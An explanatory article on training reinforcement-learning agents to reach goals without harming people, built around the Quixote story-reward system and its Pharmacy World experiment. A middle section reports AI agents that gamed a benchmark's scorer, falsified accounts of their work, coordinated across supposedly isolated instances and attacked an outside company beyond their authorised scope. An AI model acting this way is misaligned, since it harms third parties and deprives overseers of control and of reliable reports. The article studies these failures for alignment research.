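# Training robots and other agents to reach their goals without harming people

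## The robot at the pharmacy: background and basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, meaning a program or robot that observes a situation and chooses actions, tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever leads to more reward. The people who set up the training don't need to know how to do the job themselves, because they can reward the agent for finishing it. But this rewards every way of finishing, including ways that injure, rob or offend people. The search for training methods that avoid this is part of value alignment, the attempt to build machines that pursue only goals beneficial to humans.

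Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), which announced work by the university's computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, gives a simple example. A person sends a robot to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, or it could deal politely with the pharmacists, wait in line and pay. If it learns only from speed and cost, it will learn to rob, because robbery is faster and cheaper. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, draws extra rewards from stories so that waiting and paying bring more reward than robbery.

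Riedl and Harrison simulated the pharmacy errand and never sent a real robot on it. *Story Time* (2016), a press release from the Office of Naval Research, one of their funders, describes the learner as a video game character.

### What "psychotic-appearing" means

Riedl said in the announcement that robots able to understand stories could "eliminate psychotic-appearing behavior". The same phrase appears in the abstract of the underlying paper, Riedl and Harrison's *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), which they presented at a workshop in Phoenix that February.

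The phrase describes how conduct looks to people, not a state of mind. In psychiatry, psychosis means a loss of contact with reality, but the pharmacy robot has no false beliefs. It has the right location for the medicine and takes the shortest way to it. An onlooker, however, sees it commit a robbery over a routine errand, without anger, need or hesitation. In an essay for HuffPost, Riedl asked why people in a restaurant don't run into the kitchen and grab food. He answered that they follow a script their society has agreed on, and that a machine without the script could behave in a way that "anyone would call psychotic". In an interview for Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil*, he ruled out malice and traced the danger to machines that do not understand what harm is.

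Researchers sometimes omitted the qualifier "appearing". In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) wrote simply of "psychotic behaviors" and gave the example of stealing drugs instead of buying them. "Psychotic" is a strong word for shoplifting, and "antisocial" would arguably have been better. Still, the experiments are consistent with using the term only to describe how behavior looks. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl studied how people perceived their agents by showing viewers pairs of replays. They asked which agent acted in a more humanlike manner, which viewers can judge without any theory of what goes on inside the agent.

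### Two demands at once

Riedl wanted the robot to make choices that "won't harm humans and still achieve the intended purpose". *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later paper Riedl co-wrote, states more generally that the designer wants the agent to achieve some effect in the world and also cares how the agent achieves it.

It is easy to train a robot to complete an errand if it may ignore people, since it can simply rob the pharmacy. It is also easy to train one only to avoid harming people, since it can stay on its charger all day without stealing anything or pushing anyone aside. (Staying there does cause harm if the patient needs the medicine, but a rule against theft or violence will not catch it.) A single number therefore cannot show whether a training method works. We need to count both completed errands and violations, which are actions that break a stated rule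 of conduct, because a robot that robs the pharmacy can complete every errand and a parked robot can avoid every violation.

Riedl used "harm" broadly. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he included cutting in line and insulting people, and said that robots that "super optimize" can do such things unintentionally. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), he included psychological harm and social disruption along with physical harm. The simulated errand tests only a small part of this. In Harrison and Riedl's version, the violation available to the agent is theft, and the list of story events includes no queue, so the simulation did not test the patient waiting that the announcement described.

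### The errand as a learning problem

Harrison and Riedl's simulation, Pharmacy World, is a gridworld: a map of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. The map has a house, a bank with money, a doctor's office and a clinic that both have prescriptions, and a pharmacy with a strong and a weak drug. The agent has to come home with one of the drugs, preferably the strong one.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the agent is and what it carries. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving left, entering a building, asking the pharmacist for the drug, or picking the drug up without asking. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. The *task reward* is the part of the reward that depends only on achieving the goal, by whatever means. Here it would be a positive reward for arriving home with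 the medicine. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the errand, from leaving the house to coming back, and the *return* is the sum of all rewards in it. An episode with three steps at −1 each and a final reward of 10 has a return of 7. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Mathematically, the whole arrangement is a *Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

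- S, the set of possible states.
- A, the set of possible actions.
- T, the transition function, which gives for each state and action the probabilities of the states that may come next.
- R, the reward function, which gives a number for each state and action.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Transitions involve probabilities because actions do not always succeed. Riedl's tutorial *Westworld Background* gives the example of a baseball player at bat. The same swing may result in a strikeout, a single or a home run, each with its own probability. In Pharmacy World, the uncertain action is the medical examination. From the state "in the clinic, no prescription", the action "get examined" leads to a prescription with probability 0.75 and leaves the agent without one with probability 0.25.

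The discount factor, γ, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Harrison and Riedl set γ to 1, so late rewards counted in full and the agent maximised the plain sum of its rewards.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Suppose the state records only the agent's position and whether it has the medicine. An agent at home with stolen medicine is then in the same state as an agent at home with medicine it paid for, so both get the same reward for being in that state. To reward them differently, a designer must reward or punish the act of taking the medicine when it happens, or add a record of the past to the state. Harrison and Riedl did the latter by making the agent's progress through a story part of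 the state.

### How Q-learning finds a policy

Harrison and Riedl trained their agents with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. This number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can afterwards. At the start the entries are guesses. After every action the agent compares the old entry with what has just happened, namely the reward it received plus the best Q-value available in the state where it ended up, and moves the entry part of the way towards that new figure:

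new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q(s, a))

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward just received, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves.

An agent in the pharmacy has money and a prescription, and asks the pharmacist for the strong drug. Harrison and Riedl used a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 1, and gave a reward of −1 for each step that did not advance the story, including asking. Suppose, for illustration, that the table still has 0 for asking, and that the best action in the next state, paying for the drug, already has a Q-value of 10. The new estimate for asking is −1 + 10 = 9, so the entry moves halfway from 0 to 9 and becomes 4.5. If the agent asks again in later episodes, and paying is still worth 10, the entry rises to 6.75, then 7.875, and keeps approaching 9. Repeated updates like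 these pass the value of a reward back, step by step, to the actions that make it possible. After enough episodes, the agent can use the table as its policy by taking the action with the highest entry in each state.

If an agent always chose the action it rated highest from the start, it would never discover anything better than its first lucky guess, so it must sometimes act at random. Harrison and Riedl's agent at first chose at random with probability 0.8, and they slowly lowered this probability over 200,000 episodes. Some random actions are bad ones, and the agent learns the value of stealing by doing it. This is harmless in a simulation but would do a good deal of harm in a real shop.

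The formula doesn't refer to other people, so it updates in the same way the entries for leaving the house and for taking medicine without asking. As Harrison and Riedl observed, an agent rewarded only for fetching the strong drug would tend to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest actions.

### Where a designer can intervene

In the learning problem, a designer can influence the agent's behavior in three places: the reward, the choice among actions, and the set of available actions.

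Changing the reward means adding reward for good conduct or subtracting it for bad. Quixote, for example, adds reward for steps that match a story about an honest errand. The agent then has an incentive to behave well, and the behavior stays in its policy after training. But the agent learns to maximize the sum of all rewards and penalties, so if theft carries a penalty of 5 and avoids penalties of 6 elsewhere, the agent will learn to steal. Changing the reward also has no effect until the agent has learned from it.

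The designer can instead leave the reward unchanged and adjust the probability that the agent picks each action, a technique called *policy shaping*. Suppose an agent at the counter would grab the medicine with probability 0.7 and ask for it with probability 0.3. A separate judge of conduct classifies grabbing as wrong, so the designer multiplies its probability by one tenth, to 0.07. After the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the agent asks about 81% of the time and grabs about 19%. The correction works immediately, even before the agent has learned anything. However, theft remains possible, and a judge that misclassifies honest purchase as theft will push the agent the wrong way.

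Finally, the designer can take actions away. Pharmacy World already restricts actions in this way, since an agent needs both money and a prescription to buy the strong drug. A designer could also remove the action "pick up the drug without asking", or add a *shield*, a component that checks every action the agent proposes and replaces those that break a rule. The agent then cannot steal, however large the reward, provided that the shield recognises theft. But the agent may be left with no way to reach its goal. Harrison and Riedl faced a version of this problem when they designed the errand. The examination can fail at both the clinic and the doctor's office, and an agent without a prescription could then finish only by stealing. They put the weak drug in the pharmacy so that the agent can always buy it and go home.

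At all three places, someone has to supply a standard of acceptable conduct. Riedl and Harrison thought that programmers could not write one out in full because there are too many things a robot should not do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* quotes a line from their paper: "There is no user manual for being human." They proposed that machines learn values from a culture's stories, whose characters act out many rules that people follow but rarely state.

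## Why a reward for the goal alone favours the harmful route

Suppose that bringing the medicine home earns a reward of 10 and every step subtracts 1. Robbery takes two steps (grab the medicine, run home), so its return is 10 − 2 = 8. Buying takes five steps (wait in line, ask for the drug, show the prescription, pay, go home), so its return is 10 − 5 = 5, and the trained robot therefore robs the pharmacy.

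The agent takes the harmful route without any wish to harm the pharmacist. Its return depends on whether the medicine arrives and how many steps that takes, and frightening the pharmacist changes neither. Waiting and paying affect the return only by adding steps.

Adjusting the numbers doesn't help much, as long as they measure only success and speed:

| Reward scheme | Return from robbery (2 steps) | Return from buying (5 steps) |
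|---|---|---|
| Goal pays 10, each step costs 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Goal pays 100, each step costs 1 | 98 | 95 |
| Goal pays 10, steps are free | 10 | 10 |
| Goal pays 10, steps are free, γ = 0.9 | 9 | about 6.6 |

Increasing the reward for the goal leaves the gap between the two routes at 3, because both earn that reward. Removing the penalty for each step makes the routes tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Discounting later rewards then favours robbery, because the robber receives the 10 one step after the first action and the buyer receives it four steps after.

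If a guard stops the robot at the door, the robbery fails and the robot has taken two steps without getting the medicine, for a return of −2. When robbery succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 8p − 2(1 − p), or 10p − 2, which is higher than the 5 from buying when p is above 0.7. So an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may behave well where it would probably be caught. But only the risk of losing the medicine deters it, so people who are too weak to stop it are not protected.

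### Better learning makes robbery more certain

With this reward, making the robot cleverer mostly makes it more likely to rob. Suppose the agent begins by choosing at random among four actions at each step, and only one of the four continues a given route. On average, it will complete the two-step robbery once in 4², or 16, attempts and the five-step purchase once in 4⁵, or 1,024, so it will usually discover the robbery long before the purchase.

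An agent that finds the purchase first may keep buying for a while, but only until more exploration teaches it that robbery has the higher value. Once it has accurate values for both routes, it buys only when it chooses at random. If it chooses at random, with equal odds for each route, with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the higher-valued route, it robs in 60% of episodes. If that probability falls to 0.1, it robs in 95%, and without random choices it robs every time.

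Planning has a similar effect. A robot that knows the map and looks two steps ahead finds the robbery but not the purchase. If it looks five steps ahead, it finds both, but it still robs because the robbery is worth 8 and the purchase only 5. It would switch only to a route worth more than 8, which would have to get the medicine home in a single step, and it is hard to think of an honest way to do that. Better foresight restrains the robot when it reveals the guard, but it also helps the robot get past him.

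*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) sets up choices of this kind in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and tries to stay alive. In one, the agent can get food by killing harmless animals such as cows or by growing plants. Killing is easier and earns about 2.5 more points of game reward, with one extra violation. Craftax also runs very fast, and each training run lasted a billion steps, so an agent can practice harmful shortcuts many times.

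### Rules that success cannot teach

In the pharmacy, causing harm increases the reward. In other tasks, harm often doesn't affect the reward, so training does nothing to discourage it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls a rule *outcome-neutral* if keeping or breaking it does not determine whether the task succeeds. Its examples are rules for agents that make phone calls on a customer's behalf, such as not repeatedly ringing someone who doesn't answer, calling only in business hours, and completing the bank's identity checks. An agent can resolve a billing dispute whether it calls at noon or at midnight.

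A reward for success alone cannot teach such rules. Li and Shi use a form of reinforcement learning common for language models, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt earns credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the agent makes four calls, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two succeed at midnight, one succeeds at noon and one fails, the average is 0.75. Each successful call gets a credit of +0.25, so training encourages each midnight call exactly as much as the noon call. If all four succeed, each gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing from the group, even if three of the calls woke somebody up.

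Li and Shi tested this on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with modest rules, such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real commands into a computer and can damage its files. Agents trained only on outcomes averaged 3.71 violations per episode there, compared with 0.66 when training included a penalty for destructive commands. The outcome-only agents solved only about 12% of the tasks, so most of their destructive commands probably didn't help them reach the goal. The agents were small language models that issued harmful commands, and outcome-only training did not discourage this.

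Li and Shi add that breaking outcome-neutral rules often raises the apparent success rate. Strictly speaking, such a rule is no longer neutral. Training leaves the agent's habits roughly as they were when harm has no effect on reward, but makes them worse when harm increases it. The rule against theft is outcome-neutral if the designer rewards success alone, since stolen and purchased medicine both complete the errand. But if each step reduces the reward, the agent earns more by stealing, which takes fewer steps.

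### The specification problem

A designer could redefine success so that only paid-for medicine counts, and in a world as small as Pharmacy World, could cover every violation this way. But in a real shop, the robot could still bring home paid-for medicine after paying with money from another customer's pocket or knocking someone over on its way to the counter. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), which Riedl and Harrison co-wrote, credits work by Soares from 2015 with the point that such harms are too many to list.

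Rules also have exceptions. A ban on leaving with unpaid medicine would stop the robot when an insurer pays later, or when the pharmacist hands over an emergency supply and says to pay tomorrow. The designer can write these exceptions in, but each needs its own conditions, such as who counts as a pharmacist and what counts as permission. If a nod from any employee is enough, the robot may do best by asking the employee least likely to understand the question.

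Even a rule that needs no exceptions can fail, because an agent may follow its wording but defeat its purpose. Frazier and colleagues warn that a sufficiently intelligent agent can do this unintentionally. In Craftax, for example, Singh and colleagues wanted to permit self-defence but forbid needless killing, so they count killing a hostile creature as a violation only if it was more than five tiles away. An agent could walk up to a distant creature and kill it at five tiles without breaking the rule.

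Craftax records only the first time in each episode that the agent kills a given kind of creature. A penalty based on those records would apply to the first cow the agent killed but not to any later ones. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by writing a separate detector that counts every death.

Designers can skip the rules and have the agent imitate people, but Frazier and colleagues see difficulties there as well. What the agent learns in one situation may not carry over to another, and people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. (How many times must a person not rob a pharmacy before the robot gets the point?)

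### Specification gaming

Researchers call it *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, when an agent scores well in a way its designers never wanted. Singh and colleagues cite Krakovna and colleagues (2020) for the term and Amodei and colleagues (2016) for the standard explanation, that the reward a designer can write down is only a rough stand-in for what the designer cares about. Skalse and colleagues (2022) later studied when improving the stand-in can lower the true reward.

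Suppose the pharmacy robot's designer regards a robbery as a loss of 20 but leaves that loss out of the written reward. The true reward is then 5 for buying and 8 − 20 = −12 for robbing. As training moves the robot from buying to robbing, the written reward rises from 5 to 8 while the true reward falls from 5 to −12. A designer who watches only the written reward will think training is going well.

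In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that develops the GPT models, was testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof of the break-in. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that many agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. An agent with such a task could not earn a reward honestly. Harrison and Riedl had put the weak drug in their pharmacy to avoid this situation.

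Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their flags, so they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained small, deliberate falsifications of what the agents had done. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a reward by adding checks to it, because these agents responded to the prospect of a stricter check by looking for ways to fool it.

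### Capable agents in 2026

The cheating led to an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so these were a small share, and some 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attacked out-of-scope software in simulations more often than its predecessors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told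 not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

The rising rates fit the argument that more capable agents find harmful routes more reliably, but they are weak evidence for it. They cover only three models, and the rate of *completed* attacks depends on skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it could not complete the attack. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra stays within its authorized scope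 better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Both findings could be correct, since a model can behave better in one set of tests than in another.

### What these cases leave open about motive

The pharmacy robot robs only to get the medicine, and transcripts suggest that the 700 agents that attacked a company also had a narrow aim rather than malice. According to Greenblatt, the reason agents gave most often for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a similar view of four incidents in which its own models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, but faulted them for recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

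An agent's stated reasons are poor evidence of why it acts as it does. Anthropic first announced that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning. The company later conceded that this reasoning did not justify so strong a claim. When its researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning or reliably report it when asked.

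Another weakness of the investigation at OpenAI is that METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Astra's behaviour in the AISI simulations is harder still to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This could indicate some regard for authorization or a search for an excuse.

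The incidents also don't prove that a goal-only reward caused the behavior. Companies train these models on a mixture of tasks, some of them intended to teach good conduct, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Claude's slanted reasoning about simulations and found no definitive cause, although more alignment training reduced the slanted reasoning.

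## Turning stories into rewards: the Quixote system

Quixote rewards an agent for doing what people do in stories about the errand it has been given. Scheherazade, an earlier program from Riedl's laboratory, first turns many short accounts of the errand into a record of what can happen and in what order. Quixote then converts that record into rewards and uses them to train the agent by Q-learning.

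### Collecting dull stories

Writing down how an errand normally goes is slow work for a programmer. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) cites a simple model of restaurant behavior that uses 87 rules and a game about a school prom that needs more than 5,000.

People could also show the agent what to do. However, Harrison and colleagues point out that demonstrators have to know the agent's surroundings and often have to act out the task physically, which elderly or disabled people may find difficult. Almost anyone can describe a trip to the pharmacy, even without having seen the map the agent will move through.

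Most existing stories are unsuitable. Riedl observes that a news report of a bank robbery describes how it differed from other robberies and leaves out what they have in common. Writers also omit what they expect readers to know. A program that learned about banks only from the news could easily conclude that most customers are armed.

Li and colleagues therefore hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write short, mundane accounts of situations such as eating at a fast-food restaurant. To make the text easier for a program to analyse, they told the writers to limit each sentence to one activity and one verb, avoid conditionals and call every character by name. In one account, John drives to the restaurant, stands in line and orders food. In another, Mary looks at the menu, decides what she wants and orders a burger.

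These stories about John and Mary are very different from the fables and novels that Riedl mentioned when Georgia Tech announced Quixote, but a robot that has to buy lunch will probably learn more from them than from *Don Quixote*.

### From sentences to events

Scheherazade first has to recognise that "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger" describe the same event. It splits each sentence into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, and compares the pairs using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. It also compares where each sentence falls in its story. At a cinema, for example, people may wait in line for tickets and later for popcorn. The wording is almost the same, but the position in the story helps the program tell the two events apart.

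The program then groups similar sentences into clusters, and each cluster becomes an event. A cluster needs a minimum number of sentences, and Quixote's designers discard any sentence that doesn't fit into one. This removes mistakes and digressions, such as meeting a school friend in the queue. It can also remove good conduct that few writers think to mention, such as holding the door for a customer on crutches.

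Next, the program compares every pair of events to see which comes first. Suppose ten stories contain both "withdraw money" and "buy medicine", and nine of them put the withdrawal first. The program calculates the probability that ten tosses of a fair coin would give fewer than nine heads, which is about 99%. If this exceeds a chosen threshold, the program accepts that the withdrawal comes first. If the stories split five to five, the figure is only 38% in either direction, and the program leaves the two events unordered. It also looks for events that tend not to occur in the same story, such as eating in the restaurant and taking the food away, and treats them as alternatives.

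The result is a *plot graph*. As Harrison and Riedl define it, a plot graph has three main parts:

- E, the set of events.
- P, the set of precedence relations, each of which requires one event to come before another.
- M, the set of mutual exclusions, each of which names two events that never occur in the same story.

Some plot graphs also mark certain events as optional. A plot graph allows every sequence that respects these constraints, including sequences that nobody wrote. In *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013), the Georgia Tech group found that stories generated this way were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people. However, a readable story can still be a poor guide for a robot.

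### Building a trajectory tree

Quixote merges the cleaned stories into a *trajectory tree*, a branching record of all the acceptable orders of events. Here are three invented stories about the pharmacy errand:

1. Leave house, withdraw money, get prescription, buy strong drug, go home.
2. Leave house, get prescription, withdraw money, buy strong drug, go home.
3. Leave house, withdraw money, buy weak drug, go home.

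The program adds one story at a time, beginning at the root of the tree. If the story's next event already follows the current point in the tree, the program moves to it. If not, it adds the event as a new branch and moves there. The first story therefore produces a single line of five events. The second shares "leave house" with the first and then branches off, and the third shares both "leave house" and "withdraw money". This gives the following tree:

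```
Leave house
├── Withdraw money
│   ├── Get prescription
│   │   └── Buy strong drug
│   │       └── Go home
│   └── Buy weak drug
│       └── Go home
└── Get prescription
    └── Withdraw money
        └── Buy strong drug
            └── Go home
```

Each entry in the tree is a *node*. The tree has eleven nodes but only six different events, because an event gets a separate node for each history that can lead to it. "Go home", for instance, appears three times. An agent that knows its node therefore knows which story events it has completed and in what order.

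### Matching events to actions

Quixote can reward an event only after that event has been matched to the agent's actions. Harrison and Riedl did this matching by hand in Pharmacy World. Most events corresponded to a single action, but "get prescription" did not, because the agent can choose to have an examination but not whether it passes, so they attached the reward to the outcome. Their tree also included failing to get a prescription as an event, so an agent that didn't get one could still continue along an acceptable branch.

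In a later version of Quixote, Harrison and colleagues automated the matching. They converted each sentence, and the label of each action, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between an event E and an action A is then an average over the n sentences in the event's cluster:

sim(E, A) = (1/n) × the sum of cos(e, A) for every sentence e in E

The cosine, cos, is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If an event has three sentences, with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its similarity to the action is 0.8. Quixote accepts every match above a chosen threshold and removes events that match nothing. (A missing or ambiguous match can lead the agent to steal after all.)

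Peng and colleagues later took a different approach, called Story Shaping. Their program builds one network of linked facts about the world from a story and another from what the agent observes, then rewards the agent according to how similar the two are. They think the method therefore still works well when an agent cannot carry out a story exactly as told.

### Assigning the rewards

In Pharmacy World, the reward for an event is a base value multiplied by the share of stories that contain it. With a base value of 10, the three invented stories give these rewards:

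| Event | Stories that contain it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave house | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Withdraw money | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Go home | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Get prescription | 2 of 3 | 6.7 |
| Buy strong drug | 2 of 3 | 6.7 |
| Buy weak drug | 1 of 3 | 3.3 |

The agent earns an event's reward only when the event comes next on its branch. Every other action earns −1. Before these penalties, the first two stories each earn 43.3 and the third earns 33.3. The agent will therefore get a prescription and buy the strong drug, as long as this takes fewer than ten extra steps.

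Suppose an agent is at the pharmacy counter with money and a prescription. If it behaves honestly, it gets −1 for asking the pharmacist, 6.7 for buying the drug and 10 for going home, a total of 15.7. (The walk itself lowers the total equally in either case, so we can ignore it.) If it grabs the drug instead, its total is −2, with −1 for the theft and −1 for arriving home. Arriving home is penalized because in this tree going home counts as an event only after a purchase.

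So Quixote discourages stealing without a special penalty for it. Taking the drug reduces the agent's reward by 1, as does asking for it or walking one square. Georgia Tech described a reward signal that "punishes other behaviors", but the only punishment in Pharmacy World is this flat penalty for every step outside the story. An agent that steals ends up with less reward because it cannot collect the rewards for buying the drug and for going home afterwards.

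Harrison and Riedl weight events by frequency because they expect storytellers to include an event more often if the outcome depends on it. This is plausible for buying the medicine, but people also leave out what seems obvious. A writer may well go straight from asking for the medicine to walking out with it, trusting readers to assume somebody paid. The weight measures how often people mention an event, which can differ a lot from how much harm results if the agent skips it.

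Setting the base value also takes judgement. Harrison and Riedl knew of no definitive way to do it and chose 10 because it gave acceptable results in Pharmacy World. They expected other environments to need different values.

### How Q-learning fills the gaps

The stories leave out individual moves, such as one square to the left. To get from "leave house" to "withdraw money", the agent has to find the bank, enter it and ask the teller, and each of these steps carries a reward of −1. The agent uses Q-learning to find an efficient route by trial and error. If it needs four steps before the withdrawal, its total reward is −4 + 10 = 6 by the time it has the money, compared with only 1 if it wanders about for nine steps first.

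The agent can also choose among stories. Harrison and Riedl contrast this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program looks for the reward function that best explains a set of example behaviors. Quixote treats the stories as the boundaries of acceptable behavior and lets the agent look for the best course within them, rather than trying to reproduce every example. In the invented tree, the agent can go to the bank before or after getting its prescription. Both orders earn the same event rewards, so the agent will learn whichever requires less walking.

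Between two story events, however, the agent again has an incentive only to be quick. If someone stands between it and the bank, pushing past them carries no greater penalty than walking around, and may save a step. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) similarly objects that stories may lack the detail needed to describe sophisticated behavior such as driving. A storyteller can write "John drove to the bank", which leaves out almost everything on the drive that might injure somebody. Riedl thought the technique best for robots that have a limited purpose but need to deal with people to achieve it, and called it a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning.

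### Why the agent must keep its place in the story

Many story events are easy to repeat. Imagine that the agent earned 10 every time it entered the bank and −1 every time it left. By walking in and out 100 times, it would earn 900, compared with at most 43.3 for completing the errand in the invented stories. With γ = 1, it would have no reason ever to stop. Discounting would not necessarily help, because with γ = 0.9 an endless series of entrances and exits is worth

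(10 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 47.9

which is still more than the errand. The agent would spend its life in the bank's doorway, and the patient would get no medicine.

Quixote prevents this by including the agent's current node in its state. Suppose the agent is at "leave house" in the invented tree. Withdrawing money earns it 10 and moves it to the node "withdraw money". No branch from there leads to a second withdrawal, so withdrawing again earns it −1. The agent also cannot move back up the tree during an episode, so it can collect the reward at each node only once.

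This divides the errand into a series of smaller problems, because at each node the agent only has to learn the best way to reach one of the possible next events. It also separates the thief from the paying customer, since they now arrive home at different nodes.

The disadvantage is that the agent has much more to learn. The Q-table needs a separate entry for every combination of situation, node and action. If a gridworld had 500 situations, a tree with 11 nodes would produce up to 5,500 states. The Pharmacy World tree, with 827 nodes, would produce up to 413,500, although the agent could never reach many of them. The agent also cannot apply what it learns at one node to another, so if it has learned the way to the bank at "leave house", it must learn it again at "get prescription".

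Harrison and colleagues consider the extra training time acceptable because Quixote is meant to run offline and only once for each environment. They also note that the learning problem grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, but the tree can grow very quickly. Three events that can happen in any order produce 6 sequences, and five produce 120. When Harrison and colleagues cleaned 60 written stories for a simulated bank robbery, they obtained about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events.

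### The Pharmacy World experiment

Harrison and Riedl first tested the method in Pharmacy World with a plot graph they drew by hand, rather than with stories from the public. The graph had 13 events, from leaving the house to going home, and generated 213 stories, which produced the tree of 827 nodes. Harrison and colleagues explain that earlier research had evaluated the story-cleaning process, and that handmade stories gave them more control when testing the new parts of the system.

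This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but the 213 stories are weaker evidence about human conduct than accounts by 213 people would be, because they are all variations on one plot that the researchers designed. An event's weight also now depends on how many of the permitted variations contain it, and no longer on how many storytellers thought it worth mentioning.

After 200,000 training episodes, the agent had learned a policy with three possible courses, depending on how its medical examinations turned out. The probabilities below assume that the two results are independent:

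- **The first examination succeeds (75%).** The agent gets a prescription at the clinic, requests and withdraws money at the bank, requests and buys the strong drug at the pharmacy, and goes home.
- **The first fails and the second succeeds (about 19%).** The agent leaves the clinic without a prescription, gets money from the bank, and then gets a prescription at the doctor's office. It buys the strong drug and goes home.
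- **Both fail (about 6%).** The agent visits the same places in the same order, but buys the weak drug before going home.

In all three cases, the agent stays within the behavior that the stories allow and never steals. Even in the third, where it has no prescription and could get the strong drug only by stealing it, it settles for the weak one.

Harrison and Riedl checked the agent's learned policy only against the stories they had used to build the reward. They did not report how often the method succeeds when training is repeated from scratch, or how many times the agent stole while learning. The experiment shows that rewards from stories can remove the incentive to steal when the researchers supply suitable stories, match every event correctly and choose numbers that work.

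### How viewers judged the agents

In an online study by Harrison and colleagues, 83 participants made 199 comparisons between pairs of replays. For each pair, they chose the agent that seemed more humanlike or rated the two as equal.

One replay always showed the Quixote agent. The other showed either a goal-only agent or a human-derived agent, selected at random. The goal-only agent had learned by Q-learning with a reward only for returning home with either drug. To create the human-derived agent, the researchers asked three people who were unfamiliar with the research to play through the errand with each combination of examination results, and copied what the majority did.

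| Quixote compared with | Examination results | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-only agent | None fail | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Goal-only agent | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Goal-only agent | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human-derived agent | None fail | 3 | 9 | 21 |
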